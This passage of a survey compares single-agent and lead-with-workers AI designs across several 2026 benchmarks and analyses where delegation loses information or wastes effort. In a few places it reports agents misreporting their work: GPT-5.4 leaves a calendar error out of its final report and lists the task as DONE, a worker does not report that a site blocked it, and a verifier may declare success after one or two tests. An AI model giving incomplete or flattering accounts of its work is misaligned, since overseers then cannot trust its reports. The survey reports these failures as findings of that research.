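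There were five designs: a single agent, three workers whose answers the software simply joined together, three workers under a lead, three workers who debated, and a mixture of the last two. All had the same tools and the same task prompts. The table gives the average share of tasks solved by the single agent and by the team with a lead:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Lead and three workers | Relative change |
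| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's questions) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

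The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so the 3.1% loss could easily be chance.

The structure of the task explains the extremes. In Finance Agent, one worker could study company filings while others studied the news and the effects on operations, and the lead could combine what they found. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks of diorite and crafting the wall. Under a lead, one worker looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. Every team design did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, by 39% to 70%.

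This is the best evidence so far for the single-agent view, but it tests that view only in part. The design gave every lead three workers, so no lead could decide to make the wall itself. PlanCraft therefore shows how much harm needless delegation does, but not how often a lead would delegate needlessly if it had the choice. Kim and colleagues also didn't tune the prompts for each model, whereas Anthropic's central claim is that a lead delegates well once it has good instructions.

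It is also unclear how well the budgets matched. Kim and colleagues say they gave every design the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial on average. But they report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the team with a lead (in units they don't explain). Since the two solved almost the same share of tasks overall, these figures imply that the team used about three times as many tokens. The step limits also suggest this, since the single agent could take 10 steps and the three workers up to 45 between them. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses are worse than they look, and some of the gain on Finance Agent may come from the extra tokens.

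Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb as well: extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. In their fitted equation, the effect of adding agents is roughly proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%.

They call this their most robust finding, and the rule fitted 94% of the 16 model-benchmark pairs on the two software benchmarks, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The term that remains significant in this stricter analysis shows only that teams also do well on jobs where one agent does well.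 In the table, a single agent scores below 45% on three benchmarks, but a lead clearly helped on only one of them. Whether the parts of a job are independent seems a better guide to when a lead will help.

A smaller result from Kim and colleagues counts against the design of Anthropic's research tool, which uses a strong lead and cheaper workers. On BrowseComp-Plus, a weak lead with strong workers did better than a strong lead with weak workers for all three companies' models, though only by 2 to 5 points on 100 questions.

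### How errors spread with and without a lead

When software joins three workers' answers without checking them, a mistake by any worker ends up in the result. A lead can compare the answers before combining them. Kim and colleagues report that, compared with a single agent, errors grow 17.2-fold with independent workers and 4.4-fold under a lead.

The figures of 17 and 4 times are estimates, from logs of the runs, of how much extra work came from coordination failures, not of how much more often teams failed. The differences in failure rates were much smaller. Across all the benchmarks, the single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, the team with a lead on 53.7%, and independent workers on 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate. Error growth by itself has no significant effect on success once the analysis includes the other measures of coordination.

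Failures to use something already established fell from 16–25% for single agents to 8.3% under a lead, even though handoffs ought to make them more common. The figure for independent workers was 24.1%. Contradictions also fell, from 12–19% for single agents to 9.1% under a lead, while coordination failures, a new type of error, occurred at 1.8%. So the leads did catch some mistakes, which counts against the single-agent view. But the team with a lead solved no more tasks overall than one agent did, so something else must have cancelled the benefit.

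A lead can also spread an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats a false claim like an infection that spreads at first if instances pick it up from each other faster than they correct it. In its tests, errors reached their maximum quickly in systems with a central hub and built up more slowly where instances communicated without one. This is compatible with what Kim and colleagues found. The lead can stop an error by catching it, but because everything passes through the lead, an error it accepts can reach every worker.

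### The reply from the other side

Defenders of delegation can accept most of this and still object that Flappy Bird is unlike the jobs they have in mind. When workers each look up the board members of a different technology company, their answers don't have to match, so there are no hidden choices to reconcile. Separate workers can even build some parts that must fit together, if the lead first specifies how those parts connect. Anthropic's example is a website's visible pages and the server behind them, which two workers can build at once if a precise specification defines how they exchange data. The pixel example suggests that writing such a specification for a game may be most of the work.

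Some jobs are also too large for one context window. Yan concedes that even an agent with a compressed history eventually reaches a limit. Newer models have larger windows but can still benefit from a lead. Kim and colleagues ran three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, where the nine models tested originally had gained nothing from a lead on average. All three did better with one: GPT-5.2 rose from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 44%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. This is only one benchmark, and the gain for GPT-5.2 is small enough to be chance, but the results count against the idea that better models need less help.

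The remaining argument for splitting work among agents is speed. Anthropic and Moonshot both reported large time savings from parallel work, but Anthropic now says that the main benefit is thoroughness and that teams often take longer overall than one agent because they do so much more computation. These claims are consistent if parallel work saves a lot of time on wide searches, where one agent would have to do the same lookups one after another, and saves little time or adds to it on other tasks.

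### Where the two views part

Both sides now accept workers that only read and report, but they still disagree on three points:

- **Loss in handoffs.** Anthropic's account implies that good task descriptions and report formats keep the loss small when a job divides cleanly. Yan's argument implies that a lead can't pass on what it doesn't know is relevant. The way to find out is to give the same divisible job to one agent and to a team, as Stojanovska and colleagues did.
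- **Judgement about the number of workers.** If leads can tell a diorite wall from a finance question, the losses on PlanCraft needn't occur in practice. Anthropic relies on written rules for this and Moonshot on training, while Cognition's small model couldn't reliably tell when it needed help.
- **The value of checking by another instance.** Cognition and Anthropic both recommend reviewers with a clean context. But Anthropic warns that a verifier may run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success, in which case the user pays for a second instance and gets little more than the first one's word.

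## What is lost when tasks and findings are handed over

Looking up the release years of five books is a nearly ideal job to delegate, because the answers don't have to fit together. If a team still does worse than one agent on such a job, the handoff is the most likely cause. Stojanovska and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum built their experiment around jobs of this kind.

### The Bochum experiment

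Every request was for several facts that a web search can settle. Some requests were for facts from before the models' training cutoff (the date their training data end), which a lead might remember, and others were for later facts that it could not have learned in training.

| Facts requested | Items per request | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| :- | -: | :- | :- |
| Release years of books | 5 | 2014–2019 | 2026 |
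| Ages of Nobel laureates at the award | 1–3 | 2014–2019 | 2025–2026 |
| Countries' GDP growth | 4 | 2019 | 2025 |
| Launch years of award-winning products | 4 | 2021 | 2026 |

Four models answered these requests in four set-ups:

- No tools: one instance answers from memory.
- Single agent: one instance searches the web and opens pages itself.
- Forced delegation: a lead without web access has to give every item to workers that have it.
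- Optional delegation: the lead may answer an item from memory or delegate it.

The lead and its workers always ran on the same model, so a mismatch in model strength can't explain differences between set-ups. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. None was new when it appeared in November 2026; a benchmark from that May, discussed below, had already used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

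The limits on tool use favoured the teams. For five books, a single agent could make 10 searches and open 15 pages. A lead could make 10 calls to workers, each with two searches and three pages, for a total of 20 searches and 30 pages. But the single agent could divide its searches unevenly between books. If four titles were easy, it had plenty of searches left for the fifth, whereas a worker could make only two for its title before it had to report.

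### What happened to accuracy

These are the average shares of items answered correctly, across all models and datasets:

| Set-up | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| :- | -: | -: |
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation did about as well as a single agent on older facts but fell 9 points behind on newer ones. Workers had web access in both cases, so the drop suggests that the lead's own knowledge matters a great deal even when the lead isn't supposed to answer anything itself.

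Letting the lead choose whether to delegate didn't help. When delegation was optional, leads answered 21% of items from memory, and some of those answers were wrong. For example, gpt-oss-120b answered from memory that the novel *The Room on Rue Amélie* was published in 2021, but when it had to delegate, it gave the correct year, 2018.

The losses varied widely between models. GPT-5 was the best single agent and lost the most from delegation. Its score on GDP growth after the cutoff fell from 0.89 when it worked alone to 0.35 when it was forced to delegate, and its score on new books fell from 0.91 to 0.60. These two results, out of 16 combinations of model and dataset after the cutoff, account for more than 5 points of the 9-point average drop. Without GPT-5, the case against delegation would be much weaker.

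Forced delegation was worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 comparisons, better in 10 and equal in one. Qwen, which was often the weakest single agent, did better under forced delegation in six of its eight conditions, by up to 25 points on new products. Claude's score rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on new GDP figures in both delegated set-ups, and from 0.73 to 0.89 on older products under forced delegation.

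Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The newer Nobel data, for instance, consist of only 12 requests. The drop for GPT-5 on GDP is far too large to be due to chance, because the 95% intervals are 0.79 to 0.98 for the single agent and 0.25 to 0.45 for forced delegation.

The experiment's design may have put delegation at a disadvantage. Five lookups take up little of a modern context window, so there was little chance to see the main benefit of separate windows. The leads' instructions were only a few sentences long and asked for "self-contained" subproblems, but lacked most of what Anthropic puts into its own, such as guidance on sources and output format. The workers, unlike the single agent, were told to use their tools "judiciously", which may have led them to skip some useful searches. The experiment is therefore a good test of plain delegation, but a weaker test of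 whether a well-instructed lead would do better.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

One of the new books was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as lead, asked its worker for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The worker correctly answered 2015, so the user got a wrong answer about the novel.

The request itself made this mistake possible. Stojanovska and colleagues quote it as asking for "the release year for each of the following", followed by a list of titles, apparently without the word "book". When a book is in the lead's training data, the lead can add "novel" or the author's name, which makes the worker's search easier. Adding the author's name, Kristen Ashley, helped the worker find the older book *Sebring*. If a title is newer than the training data, the closest match the model has learned may be a song or a film with the same name.

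GPT-5's results fit this explanation well. Under forced delegation, it named a medium (book, film, song) for up to 98% of the older books. When it did so, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for new ones. The instruction to make each subproblem self-contained may have encouraged GPT-5 to name a medium, since a bare title isn't self-contained.

A single agent also guesses. When GPT-5 worked alone and added a medium to its first search for a new book, the medium was correct only 63% of the time. But when it saw the search results, it still had the user's original words and its own guess in the same context window. If it had guessed that the user meant a song and the results were full of reviews of a new novel, it could drop that guess.

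Delegation splits up this evidence. The lead has the whole list, in which the other four titles are also books, but it can't search. The worker can search, but the lead has given it only one title and called it a song. The worker can't tell whether the lead got the word "song" from the user or guessed it.

A worker doesn't always correct the lead's mistake when it finds contrary evidence. GPT-5, acting as the lead, asked a worker for "the most notable film or short film" titled *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The worker's search results pointed to the novel three times, but it still guessed 1913, and the lead passed that on to the user.

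### Errors that stay with the worker

Information is also lost when workers report back to the lead. In one request about GDP, the lead told a worker to get a figure from the World Bank's website. The site's rules against automated visitors kept the worker out, and the worker didn't report this. The lead then gave another worker the same task, and the same rules kept that worker out.

Neither the lead nor the next worker received the error message. A single agent would have had it in its context window and could have tried another site.

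Failed page visits were common in every set-up. When a single agent tried to open a page, the site refused access 13% of the time, compared with 17% under forced delegation. The difference in what happened afterwards was much larger:

| | Single agent | Forced delegation | Optional delegation |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Items correct after a site refused access | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Items correct after a page had no readable text | 60% | 50% | 45% |

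The 73% is close to the single agent's overall accuracy, so refused pages seem to have done it little harm. The 54% is well below the overall figure for forced delegation. Stojanovska and colleagues say only that the missing error messages may contribute to the difference. Refusals were also especially common on GDP questions for GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, where delegated accuracy may also have been low for other reasons.

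They then tried the obvious remedy and told workers to report every page they couldn't open, with its address. Accuracy on the GDP questions changed as follows:

| Model and set-up | Before the reminder | After the reminder | Single agent |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
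| gpt-oss-120b, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The reminder recovered about a sixth of the loss for GPT-5 under forced delegation, but increased the loss by about as much for gpt-oss-120b. Thirty requests per row are too few to firmly establish either change, but a large, reliable benefit would probably have shown up.

Agents received a second reminder not to repeat a search in slightly different words. The share of such repeats fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5, so the reminder had almost no effect. Neither reminder addressed the false assumptions in the task descriptions.

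### One answer as a chain

A delegated answer normally has to survive three steps. The task description has to preserve the user's question, the worker has to answer it correctly, and the lead has to use the report. *The Night We Met* failed at the first step. A request about *A Gathering of Shadows* failed at the third, when the lead rejected the worker's correct year, 2016, because it believed the book came out in 2022. (Rejections of correct answers were rare, though leads fairly often delegated the same item again.)

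If each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well, the chance of a right answer is their product:

P(right answer) = P(task preserved) × P(worker correct) × P(report used)

Here it is with invented numbers, for a model that would get 90% of the titles right on its own:

| | Task preserved | Worker correct | Report used | Right answer |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Familiar titles | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
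| New titles | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

In the first row, both handoffs work nearly every time, and the team still loses 6 points. Only the first probability differs in the second row, but the loss grows to 28 points even though the workers are just as good. The formula leaves out cases where luck makes up for a failed handoff, such as when a second worker gets a better description.

The product also suggests why delegation could help a weak model and hurt a strong one. In the first row, the two handoffs together multiply accuracy by 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. If a single agent is right 90% of the time, a worker would have to be right 97% of the time for delegation to break even. If the single agent is right only half the time, perhaps because the material from several lookups confuses it, a worker with one lookup would have to be right only 54% of the time. This would fit Qwen's gains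 and GPT-5's losses, but four models are too few to confirm this explanation.

### Why a report can't beat a perfect reader

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make the theoretical case for the single agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the context of a single agent, and M the message that an instance writes on the basis of C. M depends on Y only through C, so a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

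I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, meaning how much C reduces uncertainty about Y. The worker that found two years for *The Lord of the Rings* and reported only "1954" is an example. Someone with the worker's whole window can write the same report and then use it, or can do something better. Someone with only the report can't recover 1955. Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent with all of C can do at least as well as a team that works from M.

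The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on assumptions about the agents. According to *PACE* (2026), both sides must have the same total budget of reasoning tokens, and the single agent must not get worse as its context grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) also objects to the second assumption, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". Context rot degrades the performance of real models, so a short report that contains the right fact may be more useful to them than the full record.

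*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) treats delegation as an optimisation problem that weighs what a model overlooks in a long context against what the handover message leaves out. A team gains when the smaller context helps more than the lost information hurts. Stronger models gain less because they can already find what they need in a cluttered context. The Bochum requests were short and GPT-5 is good at reading, so little would be overlooked even without delegation.

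In the synthetic tasks of *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), models sometimes failed to use messages that contained everything they needed. Some apparent handoff losses are therefore probably ordinary errors by the receiving instance.

### Handoffs between specialised agents

Web lookups are short and read-only, but work in a company may require an agent to open a ticket, change a personnel record and then ask a colleague to continue. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EntCollabBench, a benchmark of 300 such tasks in a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments, including IT, human resources, engineering and an approval centre. Each agent has its own memory and can use only the tools its role permits, so every task requires at least one handoff between departments.

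The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53% and GPT-5.4 42%. Yu and colleagues sort the failed handoffs into three groups.

Sometimes an agent reached a part of the task that belonged to another role, such as sending emails and arranging a meeting, and never called the agent that handles it. In one run, Qwen3.5-122B correctly sent an email and created a calendar event, then tried to update a help article itself. The article was never updated because Qwen3.5-122B lacked the tools to do it.

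In other runs, the handoff left out content that the receiving agent needed. One agent asked another to update an article but didn't include the article's text. The second agent asked for it, but the first had already stopped working on the task.

In the third group, agents handed off work in the wrong order. One agent asked a tester to change a file on a branch (a separate line of work on the code) that didn't exist yet. The tester failed, and the first agent then created the branch but never resent the request. In other tasks, a developer agent created a file and then asked the tester to create it, and the tester failed because the file already existed.

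Yu and colleagues also point out that individual agents had a much higher success rate than whole tasks, and take this as a sign that handoffs are the main bottleneck. The gap isn't very strong evidence by itself, because it would exist even if handoffs added no difficulty. In the single-stage tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agents passed about 88% of their parts. If a task needs four agents and each succeeds 88% of the time, all four succeed only about 60% of the time (0.88⁴).

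The agent that maintains help articles passed 64% of the time when it started a workflow and received the user's instructions directly, and 46% of the time when another agent started the workflow. The tasks in the two groups differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but one would expect such a gap if instructions degrade when one agent passes them to another.

The benchmark has no single-agent baseline because its permissions don't allow one agent to use every tool. A company may well want those permissions, so that the agent answering customers can't read personnel files. The results therefore show where handoffs fail when an organisation needs them, but not whether one agent with every tool would have done better.

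### What better task descriptions could repair

An agent delegated an article update without the article's text, even though the agents' instructions already told them to "provide all required context" when delegating. A general reminder evidently isn't enough to prevent this, which matches the Bochum results.

A fixed form might work better than a paragraph. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts insurance claims and passes them on for assessment. The agent could send named fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. Software can then reject the handoff if a field is empty. The framework also cites GitHub's engineers, who attribute unreliable handoffs in ordinary language to "missing structure, not model capability".

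A form only covers what its designer foresaw, however, and agents can still omit information it requires. In the enterprise benchmark, agents had to end their reports with DONE, UNDONE and ERROR entries. GPT-5.4 tried to create a calendar event with the wrong calendar name and got an error message. It left the event out of its final report and listed the work it had completed under DONE. Software could check that the ERROR entry exists, but it would have to compare the report with the record of the agent's actions to notice that the calendar error is missing.

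Binding requirements need special care in a handover. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where one agent had correctly found that an action must wait until some condition was met. When a summary or plan passed this finding on to the next agent, the requirement often became a caveat. For example, "do not release before the security review is finished" might become "note that the security review is still open", which is true but no longer blocks the release. When the next agent received the recorded state directly, every requirement survived. The loss therefore comes from rewording, and a lead can avoid it by copying the requirement exactly.

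Choosing what background to give a worker is harder. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared giving workers no context, the lead's full context or a selection made by the lead, on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. Workers given the selection scored highest. This supports Anthropic's side, since it means a lead can improve on both a bare task and a complete copy of its own history.

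Models don't always choose well what to tell workers. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 27 models on writing instructions for several workers with different roles. The models often left out background that more than one role needed. In one pair of similar handoffs, about a quarter of the time, they sent the material to a role that shouldn't have had it. The lead has to work out what a worker doesn't know while its own context window holds all the information the worker is missing.

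These losses may shrink as models improve. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a lead plans a business agent and a coding worker builds it from the lead's written instructions alone. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields were lost in the handoff. Srivastava and colleagues report that this design hurts the performance of weaker models more and doesn't hurt that of the strongest. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher with this forced handoff than in Claude Code (55.7% against 51.7%), with about the same number of tokens.

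A 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues is less encouraging, though it used models weaker than Claude Opus 5. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they examined more than 200 tasks in seven multi-agent systems and attributed about 42% of the failures to poor specifications and design and about 37% to breakdowns between agents. They found that simple changes to prompts didn't fix the problems.

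### What follows from separate windows

Careful descriptions would not prevent every loss. A lead that confidently mistakes a new novel for an old song has no reason to change its description. If the lead included the user's exact words and marked its own additions as guesses, the worker could at least question them. The two reminders tested in Bochum didn't cover this approach, which seems more promising than banning additions. A ban would also have removed the author's name that helped with *Sebring*.

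Reports can also omit information the lead may need. A worker can list every page it failed to open, but it can't predict which of its other observations will matter once the lead has the other workers' reports, and passing on everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

Designers can keep the full record available without loading all of it, as Claude Code does with many finished workers. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a similar design for agents that write machine-checked proofs about software. The system saves each worker's complete transcript, and the lead can either start a new worker or continue an old one from where it stopped. A second attempt can then begin with the record of what went wrong in the first, which would have helped with the World Bank's website. The lead still has to suspect that a worker's short report leaves out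 something important, which is hard when an answer such as "2015" is a plausible release year.

The problem with new titles will persist in newer models. Their training cutoffs are later, but people will keep publishing books after each cutoff, and users are especially likely to need a web search for those books.

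## How many workers a lead starts and how often they overlap

Most requests don't divide into parts as clearly as a list of five book titles does. If a student asks for a survey of recent papers on language models, with a spreadsheet and a set of slides, the lead could do everything itself, start two workers or start nine. It has to choose before it knows how long each part will take.

Adding a worker shortens a job only if that worker can do part of it without waiting for the others. Suppose a job has 24 independent lookup steps. A second worker cuts the wait from 24 steps to 12, a third to 8 and a fourth to 6, so each addition saves less than the one before. The overhead of each addition doesn't shrink in the same way, because every worker has to load its own instructions and adds two handoffs that can lose information. Once there are more workers than separate parts, the extra workers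 can only repeat work or do something nobody needs.

### Critical steps in parallel and in series

*MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the time a job takes in critical steps, where a step is one turn in which an instance calls tools or writes a reply. A batch of parallel workers adds only the steps of its slowest worker to the count. Moonshot used the same count to train Kimi K2.5.

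Suppose the job is to compare rents in three cities. Each city takes eight steps to research, and a worker needs one more step to report back. The lead needs one step to start a batch of workers and three to write the comparison.

| How the lead does the job | Total steps | Critical steps |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Alone | 27 | 27 |
| Three workers at once | 31 | 13 |
| Three workers, one after another | 33 | 33 |
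| Three workers at once, one of which takes 30 steps | 52 | 34 |

Running workers in series adds six steps without saving any. In the last row, one slow worker makes delegation slower than if the lead had worked alone, even though the lead divided the job sensibly.

### How often leads delegate when they needn't

The MS-EVAL benchmark, published in October 2026, has 166 tasks from eight areas of work, such as course management, online shops and academic research. For each task, Ding and colleagues decided whether a lead should use workers and, if so, wrote a plan for dividing the job. They judged that 89 tasks needed workers and that a single agent could do the other 77 efficiently.

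The student's survey is one of the 89. Its plan uses nine workers in three batches: two to study the guidelines and find candidate papers, five to read one paper each, and two to write the spreadsheet and the slides.

Eight models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a lead that could use specialised workers or do the work itself. The last column of the table is calculated from the published cost index and covers only solved tasks on which the lead used workers.

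| Model | Delegated when one agent was enough | Worked alone when the plan called for workers | Change in success rate (points) | Cost relative to single agent |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | −21.7 | 2.6× |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | +4.2 | 1.5× |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | +10.2 | 1.6× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 0.0 | 2.0× |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% | +1.2 | 2.1× |
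| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | −4.2 | 1.9× |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | +10.2 | 1.0× |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | +3.6 | 1.7× |

GPT-5.6 Sol started workers on 72 of the 77 tasks that didn't need them. It failed 45 tasks that it had solved as a single agent and solved only nine that it had previously failed. MiniMax-M3 hardly delegated, while Claude Sonnet 5 fairly often made both mistakes, starting workers on tasks that didn't need them and working alone on tasks that did.

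The success rates don't closely follow either kind of mistake. Qwen-3.8-Max and Kimi K3 improved by the same amount, although Qwen delegated needlessly more than three times as often. Much of the improvement also didn't come from workers. In 559 of the 1,328 pairs of runs that Ding and colleagues compared, the lead never started a worker. It did better than the single agent in 305 of these and worse in 254. Since no worker took part, the differences must come from the lead's longer instructions or from chance. MiniMax-M3, for example, solved 26 tasks as a lead that it had failed as a single agent, 24 of them without delegating.

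### Where the extra steps went

In one of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's tasks, a literature review, the lead gave five workers one topic each, as the plan recommended, and they searched in parallel. It then started a sixth worker to write the Word document, and this worker alone took 70 steps. The whole job took 97 critical steps, nearly twice the 51 that DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed as a single agent. The lead was right to divide the reading, but it should have written the document itself, since it already had all the findings in its context window.

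GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem with a report on teaching assistants' workloads. One worker spent only a few steps looking at the data and returned a summary that left out important details. The workers that wrote the spreadsheet and other outputs relied on that summary, and the job failed after 41 critical steps. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in 21. According to Ding and colleagues, errors passed along like this account for 33 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 45 lost tasks. Extra workers can therefore make a task fail as well as raise its cost.

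In another task, the lead had to collect information about course enrolments and present it as a spreadsheet, a slide deck and an online sheet. GPT-5.6 Sol started four workers one after another and took 63 steps, compared with 25 when it worked alone. GLM-5.3 ran its workers in parallel and took 23 steps, compared with 36 alone. This shows why the arrangement of workers matters as much as their number. However, GLM-5.3's team took only two fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol working alone.

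Delegation sometimes allows a model to finish a task it failed alone. As a single agent, Kimi K3 reached the 100-step limit on one task before finishing, but it completed the task in 67 critical steps when workers shared the reading. However, MiniMax-M3 also reached the limit on a task that it later solved in 48 steps without workers, so two runs can differ a lot for reasons other than delegation. Such cases can show how delegation helps or hurts, but not how often it does.

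### How much the instructions matter

The same model can delegate too often or too rarely depending on the workers it has available, so the table isn't simply a ranking of the models' judgement. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only general workers (a planner, one type for exploring and one for making changes), it delegated on 9.0% of the tasks that didn't need it and failed to delegate on 52.8% of those that did. With specialists such as a financial analyst and a report builder, the figures were 57.1% and 16.8%. A list of specialists may make it easier to find a worker that seems to fit.

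The instructions probably encouraged delegation too. Ding and colleagues told the lead to delegate a subtask only if it needed multiple reasoning steps or consecutive tool calls, and if it produced a result that someone could check separately. Most parts of an office task meet that condition. GPT-5.6 Sol may have delegated so often partly because it followed this rule literally.

The models also ran at different reasoning settings because each used its provider's default, which was medium for GPT-5.6 Sol and maximum for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The software was adapted from Moonshot's Kimi-Code, which may have suited Moonshot's own model.

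### Whether missed delegation is a mistake

Ding and colleagues read the task descriptions, tools and expected outputs to decide which tasks needed workers. They aimed to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploratory reading out of the lead's context window. Using workers on a task can serve both aims and still not be worthwhile.

In a test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the plans and told to follow them, and it made almost no mistakes about when to delegate. Compared with a single agent, it took about 13% fewer critical steps on solved tasks but cost about 3.2 times as much (both figures follow from the published indices). Its success rate stayed almost the same.

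A lead that ignores one of these plans may be making a reasonable choice, particularly if the user cares more about cost than speed. Kimi K3 missed half of the recommended delegations but was the only model whose delegated tasks did better on all three of success, speed and cost. Needless delegation is easier to call a mistake, because the annotators saw no advantage in using workers on those tasks.

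The benchmark gives little information about overlap. It compares the lead's assignments with those in the plan, but it counts several read-only workers with the same assignment as one. Ding and colleagues did this to avoid penalising a lead for using a different number of workers to do the same thing. If a lead sends three workers to read the same page, the duplication will show up in the cost, but not necessarily in this comparison or in the count of critical steps.

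### How leads perform when they have to delegate

*SwarmBench*, published in August 2026, measures how well a lead divides a job, chooses workers from a pool of six smaller models and combines what they return. Leads can't use tools or answer by themselves, and the software hides part of the task from them, so the benchmark can't measure whether a lead should have worked alone.

Its 400 examples cover eight kinds of task. In one, workers have to download an average of about 11 files from a set of pages that also contains drafts, duplicates and outdated versions. In another, the lead directs scouts and carriers on a map that is mostly hidden at first. Scouts find keys and open treasure chests, and slower carriers take the chests to a base.

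*SwarmBench* uses a language model to grade each lead from 0 to 100 on dividing the job, creating and briefing workers, and combining results. Under the grader's instructions, a lead scores high on creating and briefing workers if their roles are specific, necessary and free of overlap, and if the structure of the task justifies their number. Vague roles, badly chosen worker models and redundant workers lower the score. The paper doesn't report how often each fault occurred. The grader's scores for this skill agreed fairly well with a person's (a correlation of 0.77).

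GPT-5.4 was the best lead on six of the eight task types and had the highest and steadiest grades. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-highest average accuracy and was the best at writing long texts and reviewing papers from several perspectives. Even GPT-5.4 scored only about 10 out of 100 on the treasure hunt and on finding the cause of software failures, so these leads were unreliable when the right set of workers depended on what earlier workers found.

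Combining results was consistently the weakest of the three skills, and weaker models had particular trouble with it. This is another reason not to start too many workers, since the lead has to combine all their reports. Of the leads, Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time, with only a moderate number of workers running at once.

*SwarmBench* also checked whether a larger budget could explain the benefit of delegating. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked as a single agent with a budget equal to its average spending as a lead, and could keep revising its answer until the money ran out. On long texts this raised its score from 26 to 31, but as a lead it scored 40.5. It also did better as a lead on reading many documents and on wide web searches, though not on software failures. However, the lead could hand parts of a task to five other models, so part of its advantage may have come from the choice of models.

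Written advice also helped leads. A model condensed GPT-5.4's earlier runs into general workflows, short tips and notes on each worker model's strengths. Four other leads improved in 14 of 16 comparisons when their instructions included this advice. In tests with GPT-5.4, the notes on worker models helped most. The advice came from runs on the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with its tasks.

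The advice could also lower scores on a different kind of job. Advice from wide web searches raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on such searches from 19 to 24, but advice from reading long documents lowered the same score to 11. A developer who writes delegation rules for one kind of job should be careful about reusing them for another.

### What developers report about current models

Anthropic's models have become more ready to start workers in some versions and less ready in others. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), an outside summary of Anthropic's guides, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 started workers less readily than Opus 4.6. The Product Compass, another outside guide, also describes Opus 4.7 as starting fewer workers by default and recommends asking for them explicitly. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* similarly advises developers to say when a job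 benefits from parallel workers, for example by telling the lead to start several at once when it has many files to read.

The later Opus 5 has the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model delegates more readily than earlier ones, which multiplies cost and time on small tasks. Its sample instruction restricts workers to large, independent pieces of work and rules out delegating anything the lead can finish "in a handful of tool calls". It also tells the lead not to use workers to check its work, because Opus 5 already does that without being asked. These rules set a much higher bar for delegating than the instructions in MS-EVAL, where two tool calls in a row could be enough.

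Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 coordinates teams well and that its workers rarely overwrite each other's files, so a model can apparently organise workers well and still start too many.

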